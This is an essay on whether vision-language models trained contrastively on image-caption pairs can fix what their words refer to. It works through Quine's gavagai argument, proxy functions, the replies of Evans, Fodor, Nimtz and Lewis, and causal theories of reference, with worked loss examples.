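# Whether learning from co-occurring words and images can settle what a model's concepts refer to

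## The question, and how a model learns from words and images

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns to relate images and text from a very large collection of pictures paired with words. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained one of the best-known, CLIP, on 400 million such pairs from the internet. Children learn many of their first words from roughly similar evidence, hearing a word while looking at the thing. Co-occurrence learning is learning what words mean from which words and scenes appear together. It can clearly teach a learner when to say "rabbit", but people dispute whether it can also settle what "rabbit" refers to.

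A parent says "rabbit" to a child who is looking at a rabbit on a lawn. A photograph of the rabbit on the lawn goes into a model's training data with the caption "a rabbit". The word could stand for the animal, the grass or an ear. The philosopher W. V. Quine described two stranger candidates in *Word and Object* (1960). One is an undetached part of a rabbit, meaning any part still attached to the animal, so the ear, the paw and the tail would each count as "a rabbit". The other is a stage of a rabbit, meaning the animal during one brief stretch of time, so the lawn would hold one "rabbit" now and a different one a moment later.

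More scenes will rule out grass as the meaning of the word, because the child will eventually see a rabbit on a kitchen floor or a lawn with no rabbit on it. More scenes will also rule out the ear, since a photograph can show a rabbit from an angle that hides its ears. The candidate meanings "rabbit" and "grass" are separable rivals, which means the learner could meet a scene that fits one but not the other.

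Any scene that contains a rabbit also contains undetached rabbit parts, and vice versa. If a bush hides everything except one paw, the paw is an undetached part, but the rabbit is still there. If the paw is cut off, it is no longer undetached. The same is true of rabbit stages, because anyone who looks at a rabbit does so during some stretch of time. These are inseparable rivals, present in exactly the same scenes. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, points out that the rivals are all "in and around" the places where rabbits are, and that whatever a rabbit causes people to say, its stages and parts typically help cause too. Requiring a word to stand for something that causes its use therefore does little to decide between them.

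The definition of separable rivals depends on scenes the learner *could* meet, whether or not it ever does. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a network on a child's head-camera recordings. The network linked the word "hand" to sand, because people mostly mentioned hands while the child was playing in sand. A few more hours of recordings showing hands without sand would probably have fixed that, but no amount of extra recording would distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts.

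### Reference and extension

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) defines reference as a relation between certain representations, such as names, mental states and pictures, and objects. The object a representation refers to is its referent. A general word such as "rabbit" also has an extension, which is everything the word correctly applies to. The extension of "rabbit" is all past, present and future rabbits, and any learner meets only a tiny sample of them.

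That is one reason why two concepts can agree on every case so far and still differ on the next. Two concepts can also differ even if they agree on every actual case. Quine gives the example of an American coin with an Indian on one side and a buffalo on the other. "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" are true of exactly the same real coins. But a novice who sees a forgery with the Indian on the front and some other design on the back may conclude that there are two kinds of Indian nickel. In that case, the two terms had different meanings for the novice even before the forgery turned up, because they already differed on a possible coin.

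"Rabbit" and "rabbit part" apply to entirely different objects: an ear is not a rabbit, and a whole rabbit is not, in the ordinary sense, a part of one. Yet both terms have something to apply to in the same scenes. Applying in the same scenes is therefore a weaker condition than applying to the same objects, and a learner from co-occurrence has only the scenes to go on.

### How contrastive training works

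Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict the words of each caption. They found this slow, since people write all sorts of things next to pictures, so they switched to the easier task of predicting only which text "as a whole" goes with which image. This method is called contrastive training.

1. Draw a batch of N image–text pairs from the data. CLIP's batches held 32,768.
2. Pass each image through one network, the image encoder, and each text through another, the text encoder. Each produces a vector, a long list of numbers, and a further step puts both kinds of vector into one shared space.
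3. Compare every image vector with every text vector by cosine similarity. This measures whether two vectors point the same way: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions.
4. Adjust both encoders so that the similarity of the N real pairs goes up and that of the N² − N mismatched pairs goes down.

With CLIP's batch size the third step yields just over a billion similarities, of which 32,768 belong to real pairs. The quantity that training tries to reduce is a penalty. For image *i*, writing $s_{ij}$ for its similarity to text *j* and *k* for a scale factor that the network also learns, the penalty is

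$$-\log \frac{e^{k s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{k s_{ij}}}$$

The fraction is the right text's share of the total, and one can read it as the probability the model assigns to the correct match. Each text has a corresponding penalty, computed over all the images, and the training score averages the two kinds of penalty.

Three pairs are enough to see what this rewards. The similarities below are invented, and *k* is 10.

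| Photograph | "a rabbit" | "a ball" | "a cup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit on grass | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Ball on carpet | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Cup on table | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In the top row, the model gives the caption "a rabbit" a probability of about 67 per cent for the rabbit photograph, so the penalty is 0.41. In the first column, it gives the rabbit photograph a probability of about 71 per cent for that caption, so the penalty is 0.35. If training changes the values in the top row to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the caption's probability rises above 99 per cent and the row's penalty falls to 0.003.

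The examples so far can't distinguish rabbits from grass, because the rabbit photograph is the only one with grass in it. If the ball were on grass instead of carpet, a text vector for "a rabbit" that actually tracked grass would be close to two photographs, with a similarity of, say, 0.8 to each. The model could then assign the caption's own photograph a probability of only about 50 per cent, and the penalty would be 0.69. A vector that tracked rabbits would have a similarity of 0.8 to the rabbit photograph alone, and its penalty would be almost zero. Training would therefore push the model away from grass. Learning from co-occurrence rules out rival referents in this way when the data include scenes where one appears without the other.

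No photograph can separate rabbits from undetached rabbit parts in the same way, because it would have to contain one without the other. Two people could also interpret the same trained model differently, one holding that its vector for "a rabbit" stands for rabbits and the other that it stands for undetached rabbit parts. All nine numbers in the table are the same on both interpretations, so the score is the same too. The only training signal is that the first image belongs with the first text, the second with the second, and so on down the diagonal, and it includes nothing about objects, parts or times.

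Routine details of training make the distinction between a whole and its parts less clear. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on random square crops of images, so a crop that cut off half a rabbit could still be paired with the caption "a rabbit" and count as a correct match.

### Newer training methods

Engineers have moved on from the 2021 recipe, but contrastive encoders remain among the most widely adopted in large multimodal models (language models that also take in images), according to *Let ViT Speak* (Fang, Lan and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind's current version, described in *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), treats each image–text pairing in the batch as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the two match.

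SigLIP 2 also learns to predict the coordinates of a box around the region that a phrase describes, and to describe the region inside a given box. A box gives some information about extent, which a caption alone does not. Within a single picture, it distinguishes the rabbit from the surrounding grass and from the rabbit's own ear. It does less to rule out the inseparable rivals. Someone who takes "rabbit" to apply to undetached parts can take the box to mark the area those parts fill together, and a box on a still image doesn't show how long the thing inside it lasts. The boxes also came from an automatic detector that worked partly from a fixed list of object categories, so any preference for whole objects in them predates the model's training. Another added task works against distinguishing part from whole, since the encoder sees a fragment of an image and has to match the vector for the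 full image.

The main alternative is to go back to predicting the caption. Fang and colleagues train an image encoder to predict each word of a caption from the image and the words before it, with a penalty equal to the sum of −log P(word | image, earlier words). This penalty depends on word order and sentence structure, which a model that matches whole texts to whole images can largely ignore, but it still depends only on which words follow which pixels. The same is true of models that drop the separate image encoder and learn from raw pixels, because they also learn from their errors on text. Most multimodal models still build on a pretrained encoder, as Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, but their experiments suggest that models learning from raw pixels will catch up at a scale well within current training budgets.

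The argument so far concerns only the training score. A network is also shaped by its architecture, the order in which it finds solutions, and the regularities of the world in its training pictures, all of which may favour one way of dividing up the world over another. If anything settles whether a concept refers to rabbits or to their parts, it must be these other influences or facts outside the model.

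### What "a model's concept" can mean

A model's "concept of a rabbit" can mean several things. It can be the vector that the text encoder produces for "rabbit" or "a photo of a rabbit". It can also be a pattern of activity inside the network that is present when the image contains a rabbit. Researchers look for such patterns with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the network's internal activity to see what that activity encodes. Or the phrase can refer only to the model's behavior, meaning which pictures it classifies as "rabbit" when asked.

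The activity of an image encoder can hold distinctions that a model's word vectors do not capture. In the study of the child's recordings, the model picked the right one of four images 61.6 per cent of the time using its word vectors, while a probe on a frozen image encoder reached 81.6 per cent on the same 22 categories. The size of that gap should be treated with caution, because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples and reached only 65.9 per cent with one per cent of them.

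A much larger comparison suggests the same. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) joined 70 image encoders to three small language models, making 210 combinations, and measured how well a probe's score on the encoder alone predicted the full model's performance on 11 benchmarks. The rank correlations ran from 0.48 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that the probe put the models in exactly the right order. This evidence is indirect because the study didn't test individual concepts, and part of the mismatch must come from testing the encoder and the full model on different tasks. Some benchmarks, for example, involve reading text in images. Still, a good probe result doesn't guarantee that the full model will perform well.

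The choice of sense matters for reference. A habit of classification picks out a set of pictures, but the extension of "rabbit" is a set of animals. Sorting photographs perfectly does not settle what the concept refers to, because the same sorting is correct whether it refers to rabbits, undetached rabbit parts or rabbit stages. A probe has the same limit if it was trained on labels for scenes. It can show that a network distinguishes scenes with rabbits from scenes without them, but not what in those scenes the network's activity stands for.

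The ambiguity may matter little in practice for rabbits, since a model that finds the right photographs is useful whichever reading is true. It can matter more for words such as "harmful", which developers also teach models from examples that may fit several readings. Suppose that everything people marked as harmful was also likely to draw complaints. A model could learn either concept and answer every training question correctly. These are separable rivals, since a harm that nobody notices would fit one concept but not the other, but the first such case may arise only after people have begun to rely on the model's judgement.

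## Quine's gavagai argument and the replies to it

In the second chapter of *Word and Object*, Quine imagines a linguist trying to translate a language that no outsider has studied, with no interpreter or related language to help. Quine calls this task radical translation. The linguist's only evidence is what people say and do, and what is going on around them at the time.

A vision-language model has evidence similar to the linguist's, but unlike the linguist, it can't ask questions while it is learning from captions. If asking questions can't settle whether a word refers to rabbits or to their undetached parts, captions are unlikely to settle it either.

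### The argument step by step

1. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a tentative translation of the whole one-word sentence.
2. Waiting for more remarks isn't enough. Suppose three sentences of the language really mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker who sees a white rabbit will volunteer one of them, and the linguist won't learn that the speaker would have agreed to the other two. The linguist has to start asking.
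3. That requires recognising "yes" and "no". If the answers "Evet" and "Yok" keep coming up, the linguist can repeat a speaker's own remarks back to them. Whichever answer this regularly brings is probably "yes".
4. The linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes what prompts a yes, what prompts a no and what prompts neither. Quine defines the stimulus meaning of a sentence as a pair of sets: all the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it, and all those that would prompt dissent. A visual stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eye over a short time. It is not the rabbit itself, since a good enough fake would prompt the same answer.
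5. If "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning, the linguist can translate one sentence as the other. This is an ordinary scientific guess, which further trials could show to be wrong.
6. It doesn't follow that the *word* "gavagai" applies to rabbits. Speakers would give the same answers if it applied to rabbit stages or to undetached rabbit parts. Quine adds two more candidates: the single scattered object that consists of all the world's rabbits, and rabbithood, a universal that recurs wherever there is a rabbit.
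7. Pointing doesn't help. A finger aimed at a rabbit is also aimed at a stage of it, at a part of it, at a portion of the scattered object and at a place where rabbithood appears.

People often retell Quine's argument as a different one, that "gavagai" could mean infinitely many things and no finite set of observations can rule out all but one. The candidates tend to include "food", "let's go hunting" and "there will be a storm tonight". Learners do face that difficulty, but the linguist can test the storm translation by seeing whether speakers still say yes to "Gavagai?" when they expect clear weather.

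Stimulus meaning covers every stimulation that *would* prompt assent or dissent, including those that never occur, so Quine already grants the linguist unlimited data. His argument would work with only two candidate translations, as long as the linguist could not use any stimulation to distinguish them.

### Asking whether it is the same gavagai

A natural next step is for the linguist to point to the rabbit's ear, then to its paw, and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" If "gavagai" meant an undetached rabbit part, the answer should be no, because an ear is not a paw. The answer should also be no if the word meant a brief stage of a rabbit and the linguist pointed to the rabbit twice, a minute apart.

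Before asking, the linguist has to know which expression means "the same". The evidence for that translation also consists of people's answers in various situations, and it is compatible with other translations. Suppose an invented language has a word "blik", a word "mo" and an ending "-ta", which the linguist is inclined to translate as "is the same as", "one" and the plural. Here are three translation manuals for this language.

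| Expression | Whole-rabbit manual | Stage manual | Part manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| gavagai | rabbit | rabbit stage | undetached rabbit part |
| blik | is the same as | is a stage of the same animal as | is a part of the same animal as |
| mo gavagai | one rabbit | rabbit stages, all of one animal | rabbit parts, all of one animal |
| gavagai-ta | more than one rabbit | stages of more than one animal | parts of more than one animal |

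The linguist points to a rabbit before and after it passes behind a log and asks whether the first is "blik" the second. The speaker says yes. This means that it is the same rabbit on the whole-rabbit manual, and that these are two stages of one animal on the stage manual, which is also true. When the linguist points to two rabbits side by side, the speaker says no, which is correct on all three manuals. When one rabbit has spent the afternoon in a hutch, the speaker agrees to "mo gavagai". This also fits the stage manual, because the many stages the hutch has held all belong to one animal.

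The question doesn't settle what "gavagai" means, because the linguist can change the translations of "gavagai" and "blik" together. If "gavagai" meant a stage and "blik" meant "is the same as", the speaker's first yes would be false, since a momentary stage is never identical to a later one. But that reading combines translations from two different manuals.

Captions that mention number or identity don't settle what "rabbit" refers to either. A model can learn how photographs captioned "two rabbits" differ from those captioned "a rabbit". But someone who reads "rabbit" as "undetached rabbit part" will read "two rabbits" as "parts of two animals", and will expect exactly the same matches between captions and images as someone who takes "rabbit" to mean the whole animal.

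Quine never produced a complete pair of rival manuals for a real language. He said this would mean doing the whole translation a second time, and he relied on the reader to see that the necessary adjustments were possible. Williams partly filled this gap by writing out exact rules of interpretation for a sizeable fragment of English. In one version "rabbit" applies to whole rabbits extended through time, in another to instantaneous stages, and in the third to the smallest undetached parts. Williams did not prove that the three agree on every sentence, and doubts that anyone could, so their agreement has to be checked one test case at a time.

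Counting is one test case for the stage reading. If stages were counted by strict identity, every stage of the rabbit in the hutch would be a separate rabbit. Williams therefore counts them by the relation "belongs to the same rabbit as", much as in the table, which gives the everyday answer in all but exotic cases. If a rabbit split in two like an amoeba, the stages before the split would belong with the stages of both later rabbits, but the stages of one later rabbit wouldn't belong with those of the other. The hutch would then contain two rabbits, but on one standard way of writing "exactly one" in logic, it would also contain exactly one. Few people have firm habits of counting animals that split, so this is little help to a linguist.

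### Evans and Fodor on combining words

In "Identity and Predication" (1975), Gareth Evans looked for problems with Quine's alternative translations in the way words combine. He asked which things "white" could apply to in the phrase "white rabbit" if "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts.

If "rabbit" refers to undetached rabbit parts, each of three readings of "white" fails. If "white" applies to white things, a brown rabbit with one white foot makes "there is a white rabbit" true, since the foot is white and is an undetached rabbit part, but no speaker would call that rabbit white. If "white" applies only to parts of white rabbits, the foot causes no problem, but the word can't describe a white house. If "white" applies to the parts of anything white, it can describe a white house, but the foot again makes "there is a white rabbit" true, because the foot is itself a white thing.

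The Quinean answer, which Williams works out, is that the standard for counting as white depends on the noun. In "white rabbit", a part counts as white if all the parts of the same rabbit together have a white outer surface. In "white ear", only the parts of the ear matter. The same tuft of fur can then count as white in a sentence about ears but not in one about rabbits, and both sentences get the correct truth values.

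Under this interpretation, what nearly every adjective applies to depends on the noun beside it. Evans thought that such complexity counted against an interpretation. Quine had already discussed a similar preference, that of linguists for taking a short word to refer to a conspicuous whole rather than to its parts. He thought this was a sensible working rule but not a law about how speakers behave. His position is weak here, because scientists in other fields also prefer simpler theories and take simplicity to be some guide to the truth. Quine treats translation differently because he thinks it has nothing to be right or wrong about, but that assumes the conclusion he was trying to establish.

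Evans also argued that the stage reading could not handle tense, since a momentary stage that is sitting still now was never running. The Quinean has a better answer to this objection. "This rabbit was running" is true if the present stage belongs to the same rabbit as an earlier stage that was running. Williams finds that some sentences need more than this. "John read *War and Peace* yesterday" isn't true at any single instant, so the rules have to let verbs apply relative to stretches of time, which complicates the stage reading but doesn't refute it.

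In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Jerry Fodor argued against reading "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" by considering speakers' words for rabbits and ears together. If the two nouns meant "undetached part of a rabbit" and "undetached part of an ear", both would apply to any attached bit of a rabbit's ear, so "something is both a rabbit and an ear" would be true. Speakers will firmly deny this, so the linguist can rule out the part reading by asking whether they accept the sentence.

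The approach that worked for "white" could work here too. When the conversation is about ears, nothing would count as a rabbit, and when it is about rabbits, every part of one would. Fodor's sentence would then be true only if the standard changed halfway through it. Williams objects that standards often do seem to change mid-sentence. Someone can say that a statue is 35 years old and that its clay is millions of years old, and switching from "statue" to "clay" is enough to change what counts as the thing's past. It is hard to say why "ear" wouldn't do the same in Fodor's sentence. A defender of the part reading might have to accept that a person tugging at a rabbit's ear could say "this is a white ear, but it is also a mostly black rabbit" and be literally correct.

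Another option is to drop Fodor's assumption that both nouns apply to the same sort of thing. If "rabbit" applies to lasting parts of rabbits and "ear" to momentary stages of ears, then both nouns never apply to the same thing. But the manual then treats two similar nouns quite differently, and the speakers' behavior gives no reason to do so.

Fodor thought the objection also defeated the stage reading, because a stage of a rabbit normally includes a stage of its ear. This seems to be a mistake, since an ear stage is part of a rabbit stage but isn't itself a rabbit stage, just as a wheel is part of a car but isn't a car. The nearest equivalent sentence for stages is "something is both a statue and a lump of clay", which most people accept. Williams therefore concludes that Fodor's case is a serious problem for the part reading but no problem for the stage reading.

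Evans and Fodor therefore rule out one of Quine's two famous candidates, or at least make it very awkward to defend. Neither rules out the stage reading, but Williams's rules for that reading presuppose that past and future things exist just as present ones do, and that a rabbit has momentary slices that are objects in their own right. A philosopher who denies that such slices exist can reject the stage reading without studying any sentences.

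### Proxy functions

In "Ontological Relativity" (1968), Quine gave the argument a more general form that doesn't require adjusting the words for "same" or "one". It uses a proxy function, a rule that swaps each object for another, one for one. As Nimtz (2005) describes it in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, one first chooses the rule, then reinterprets the language so that every name stands for the proxy of the thing it used to stand for, and every predicate applies to the proxies of the things it used to apply to.

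Suppose a world has three inhabitants: Flopsy, a white rabbit; Mopsy, a brown rabbit; and Rex, a brown dog who is chasing Mopsy. The rule *f* maps Flopsy to Mopsy, Mopsy to Rex, and Rex to Flopsy.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Flopsy" | Flopsy | Mopsy |
| "Mopsy" | Mopsy | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | Flopsy |
| "rabbit" | Flopsy, Mopsy | Mopsy, Rex |
| "dog" | Rex | Flopsy |
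| "white" | Flopsy | Mopsy |
| "is chasing" | Rex → Mopsy | Flopsy → Rex |

On the new interpretation, "Flopsy is white" is about Mopsy, and it is true because "white" now applies to Mopsy. "Rex is chasing Mopsy" is true because the pair Flopsy and Rex is the one that "is chasing" now covers. "Mopsy is white" was false and still is. There are still exactly two things that "rabbit" applies to, and still nothing that is both a rabbit and a dog. In general, for any object *x* and predicate *P*,

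$$x \in P \quad \text{if and only if} \quad f(x) \in f[P]$$

where *f*[*P*] is the set of proxies of the things in *P*. The names and predicates shift together, so every sentence keeps its truth value.

The rule *f* must be one-to-one. If it sent both Flopsy and Rex to Mopsy, then "something is both a rabbit and a dog" would become true. The part reading can't be produced by a one-to-one rule, because each rabbit has many undetached parts. The translator therefore has to adjust the words for identity and number, and Evans and Fodor found their counterexamples in those adjustments. A proxy function leaves "same", "two" and "both" unchanged, so the counterexamples don't arise. Nimtz reports that Quine all but abandoned the older argument in favour of proxy functions.

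The table covers a single moment, but speakers say "it is raining" at some times and not at others. A rival interpretation has to match the truth of each sentence in every possible situation. Nimtz points out that the recipe can meet this requirement if one applies the rule separately in each situation, as Hilary Putnam had seen.

The rule can be arbitrarily strange. Quine suggested one that maps each physical object to the rest of the universe, so that "Tabitha", the name of a cat, would refer to the whole universe except the cat.

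### Does use rule out the strange proxies?

Nimtz replies that Quine's own view of language excludes most of these rules. What a speaker says often depends on one region of the surrounding situation. For example, a hiker shouts "A tiger!" because of what is in one patch of undergrowth. According to Nimtz, a correct interpretation has to respect that dependence, so a tiger's proxy must always be in the same place as the tiger. This rules out numbers, the cosmos minus the tiger, and the tiger's shadow as proxies.

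Nimtz adds two more requirements. The proxies for tigers should all be of one kind, so "tiger" can't apply to a whisker on one occasion and the tip of a nose on another. They should also be able to cause things, since tigers cause people to shout, and Nimtz argues that a centre of gravity can't cause anything. Nimtz can find only a few rules that pass all these tests, those that map a tiger to its surface or its texture, and concludes that reference is at worst slightly blurred.

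A Quinean can dispute the first step. On Quine's account, the situation prompts assent to the whole sentence "There's a tiger", and a proxy function doesn't change the conditions for assent. The sentence is still true in exactly the situations that contain a tiger, even if "tiger" now applies to numbers. Nimtz assumes that an utterance can depend on a place only if its words refer to something in that place. The assumption is plausible, and anyone who thinks reference requires a causal link will accept it, but it goes beyond the facts about when people assent to sentences.

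Even if Nimtz is right, the reading on which "rabbit" applies to rabbit surfaces is one of the surviving rivals, and it matters for models that learn from images. A rabbit's surface is present whenever the rabbit is. Each rabbit has only one surface, which is not the surface of its ear, so Fodor's objection doesn't apply. Whether the surface counts as a different cause from the animal depends on how finely one divides up causes, and Nimtz notes that Quine himself divided them coarsely. A photograph of a rabbit records light from its surface, so a model that learned from photographs would have no evidence in its images against this reading.

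### Looking inside the speaker

Quine and Nimtz both argue from behavior. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed looking inside the speaker's head as well. Let G be whatever becomes active in the brain when the speaker says "gavagai". With enough observations, one can check whether G predicts rabbits better than it predicts storms. G can't predict rabbits better than it predicts undetached rabbit parts, but Armstrong is content to treat the two as synonymous if no situation the speaker would normally encounter distinguishes them.

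But Armstrong suggests a further test. The speaker may have an internal variable P that corresponds to "part of an animal" and another, U, for "undetached". If P and U become active along with G, that is some evidence that the speaker thinks of rabbits as undetached parts. If they stay inactive, that is evidence that the speaker doesn't.

A Quinean can first ask how anyone knows that P corresponds to "part". Presumably researchers found that P is active when the speaker sees or talks about parts of animals. This is another correlation with scenes and sentences, so someone who favours the part manual can reinterpret P along with everything else. Armstrong accepts a related limit, since the test concerns how G connects with other variables in the brain and doesn't settle how G connects with the outside world.

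What a person refers to can also differ from what else they have in mind. Someone can talk about a hand without thinking of it as part of a body, so "gavagai" could still apply to parts when P is inactive. It could also apply to wholes when P is active, since a person who sees a whole rabbit may well notice its ears and paws.

Quine's broader answer was that the wiring of a speaker's brain is irrelevant, even if a scientist could trace it, because he was studying what people share when they share a language. He allowed that two bilingual people might each have a definite system of translation in their nerves. But the two systems could conflict even if both people spoke each language in exactly the same way.

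This is the weakest part of his case. If two speakers differ in how G connects with P, that is a real difference between them, and one can deny that it bears on meaning only by already assuming that nothing but outward behaviour does. Armstrong's test is also practical for a neural network, because researchers can record all of its internal activity. They could train one probe for rabbits and another for parts and see how the two relate. The result would help show how the model organises what it has learned, although the labelled examples used to train each probe would be open to the same rival readings.

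### Not knowing and there being nothing to know

Suppose the linguist can't decide between rabbits and rabbit stages. We could conclude that the word refers to one or the other and the linguist can't find out which, just as there is a fact about how many rabbits were alive at noon on a given day in the year 1200, though nobody will ever know it. Or we could conclude that there is no fact about which it refers to, just as there is no fact about whether Sherlock Holmes had an even number of hairs on his head, because Conan Doyle never settled it and nothing else could.

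Quine held that there is no fact about whether the word "gavagai" applies to rabbits or to their stages, just as there is no fact about how many hairs Sherlock Holmes has. He did think there was a fact about whether the sentences "Gavagai" and "There's a rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning. He first called his thesis the "inscrutability of reference", which sounds like a claim about ignorance, and later said that "indeterminacy" would have been the better word. The thesis differs from ordinary scepticism, which accepts that there are facts and doubts only that people can know them, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* calls the results "skeptical conclusions".

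The argument for this needs two premises, which Nimtz sets out:

- Facts about how speakers use their language are the only facts that determine what words refer to.
- Those facts are compatible with many radically different interpretations.

Together, the two premises imply that nothing makes one interpretation the correct one. Without the first premise, the second supports only the weaker conclusion that someone who knew everything about use but nothing else couldn't tell which interpretation is correct. The gavagai story and the proxy functions support only the second premise.

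Quine argued for the first premise by saying that people learn language by watching what others say and do, so meaning can't include anything that behavior couldn't reveal. But the evidence people use to learn a fact needn't be what makes it true. Shopkeepers learn what a sack of flour weighs by reading a scale, but the reading doesn't make the sack heavy. Philosophers who reject the premise have proposed other things that might fix reference, such as a word's history, the function of the inner state behind it, or the fact that some groupings of things are more natural than others.

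The stronger conclusion also applies to the translator's own language. If use leaves "gavagai" indeterminate, it leaves the English word "rabbit" indeterminate too. Nimtz regards the reply that "rabbit" obviously refers to rabbits as a way of avoiding the problem, because everyone can agree to that sentence, including someone who interprets every word in it by way of a proxy function. Nimtz also thinks Quine's conclusion has very serious consequences, because if no word stands in a definite relation to anything, people can't use words to pick out one thing and not another, and their thoughts couldn't do so either.

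Two engineers might agree about every match a trained model makes but disagree about whether its concept is of rabbits or of rabbit stages. If the modest conclusion is right, their disagreement is real, and they should look for evidence beyond the matches, perhaps in how the model acquired the concept or how it uses the concept internally. If Quine is right, they don't disagree about the model and are only describing it in different ways.

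## Whether history, function or the world's structure fixes reference

If something besides use helps to fix reference, the main candidates are the structure of the world, a word's history and an inner state's function. Each can settle cases that co-occurrence leaves open, but it is less clear that any of them can determine whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits, their undetached parts or their temporal stages.

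### Naturalness

In "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), David Lewis answered an argument by Hilary Putnam. Putnam pointed out that if words refer to whatever makes the speaker's overall theory of the world true, countless ways of assigning objects to words will qualify, provided the world contains enough objects. Quine's proxy functions produce some of these assignments. Lewis concluded that something other than the speaker's beliefs must narrow the choice.

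In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Chalmers describes the view that naturalness helps fix what words refer to. The fundamental things of physics are perfectly natural, and anything else is more natural the more easily one can define it in terms of those fundamental things. When several candidates fit what speakers say equally well, the word refers to the most natural one, so "gold" refers to the element and not to a mixed category of gold and fool's gold. Philosophers call this view reference magnetism because natural things seem to attract words.

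Putnam's general answer to such proposals was that "words refer to natural things" is just more theory, another sentence whose words anyone can reinterpret along with the rest. But Lewis thought naturalness helps fix what words refer to regardless of what speakers believe about it, even if they have never heard of it.

Naturalness works well against the strangest proxies. Any definition of "the whole universe except this rabbit" has to define the rabbit and then add something. The same seems true of "undetached rabbit part", which adds "part" and "undetached".

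Rabbit stages are harder to exclude, and the standard worry about Lewis's proposal is that physics doesn't obviously rank rabbits above rabbit stages. A definition of a rabbit in terms of particles would presumably describe how the particles are arranged at a moment, and then how one arrangement has to lead to the next for it to remain the same animal. A definition of a rabbit stage could include only the first part. Someone might object that a rabbit-shaped cluster of particles that existed only for an instant wouldn't be a stage of any rabbit, so the definition of a stage has to mention the whole animal too. Nobody has written out either definition, so it is hard to say which would be shorter.

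One could instead appeal to biology, since rabbits breed, age and catch diseases, and momentary rabbit stages do not. This is a good reason to think that rabbits are the more useful category, but it replaces Lewis's measure with a different one, and anyone who defends it would have to explain why biology should decide what words refer to. Researchers who study natural latents, which are hidden variables that explain why many parts of a system are correlated, look for the world's structure in statistics.

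Chalmers doubts that naturalness fixes reference from outside the speaker's beliefs. Naturalness seems to matter a lot for "mass", less for "weight" and hardly at all for "Canberra", and these differences match how far speakers expect each word to pick out something natural. If naturalness could override what informed speakers would say on reflection, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders. Chalmers is also suspicious of a more modest version in which naturalness only breaks ties. Naturalness would then need to fix the reference of just one word, "natural", and speakers' theories could fix the reference of the others.

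Use fits rabbits and rabbit stages equally well, so Lewis needs naturalness only to break the tie. The disagreement over how naturalness works also matters for trained models. If it works only through speakers' judgements about reference, it can't help settle what a contrastive model's words refer to when the model makes no such judgements. If it works independently of those judgements, it would apply to any system whose words fit several candidates equally well, whatever happens inside the system.

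### History

Saul Kripke's account in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) starts with names. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, divides it into two steps:

1. Someone fixes the referent, either by pointing at a thing and naming it (a "baptism") or by describing it.
2. Other people pick up the name and pass it on. Each newcomer has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark hasn't joined the chain.

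A speaker at the end of the chain may know almost nothing about the referent. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student called Luke whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a sentence crediting him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though his one belief about "Peano" fits Gödel.

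Putnam made a similar argument about words for kinds. On an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on Earth and Twin Earth would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each population had been naming. Putnam added that people rely on experts, so someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to beeches with the word "beech", and is wrong if they call an elm a beech.

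History can therefore settle which of two candidates a word refers to, even if no speaker can tell them apart, as long as only one of them was present when people used the word. But rabbits, rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts were all present whenever anyone named a rabbit, so every causal chain leads back to all three, and history can't settle which one the word refers to.

The namer would have to make the choice when introducing the word. Kripke imagined a baptism of gold along the lines of "the substance in those items over there, or in almost all of them". For rabbits, the equivalent might be "the kind of animal that those things over there belong to". This picks out whole rabbits if "animal" already applies to whole animals, but a Quinean can ask whether it does. On Nimtz's later analysis, which Koch draws on, "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the liquid in a certain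 sample, so another general word, "liquid", determines which similarities count. Philosophers call this difficulty the qua problem, because the namer has to pick out the thing *as* an animal and not as a stage or a part of one.

A supporter of the causal account can reply that people already thought of rabbits as whole, lasting animals when they named them. That may well be true, but then the way people think explains why the word refers to whole rabbits, and the causal chain only preserves that reference.

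### What language models inherit

Ants crawling through sand could happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The marks would not refer to Peano, because nothing connects them to him. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model's output is more like the ants' trail or more like a message written by a person. Sceptics argue that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that symbols alone don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings in a model's training data have histories of people using them to refer, and that these histories may be enough for the model's words to refer, even if the model has no access to them. Captions are human sentences too, so the same argument would apply to the word "rabbit" in a vision-language model.

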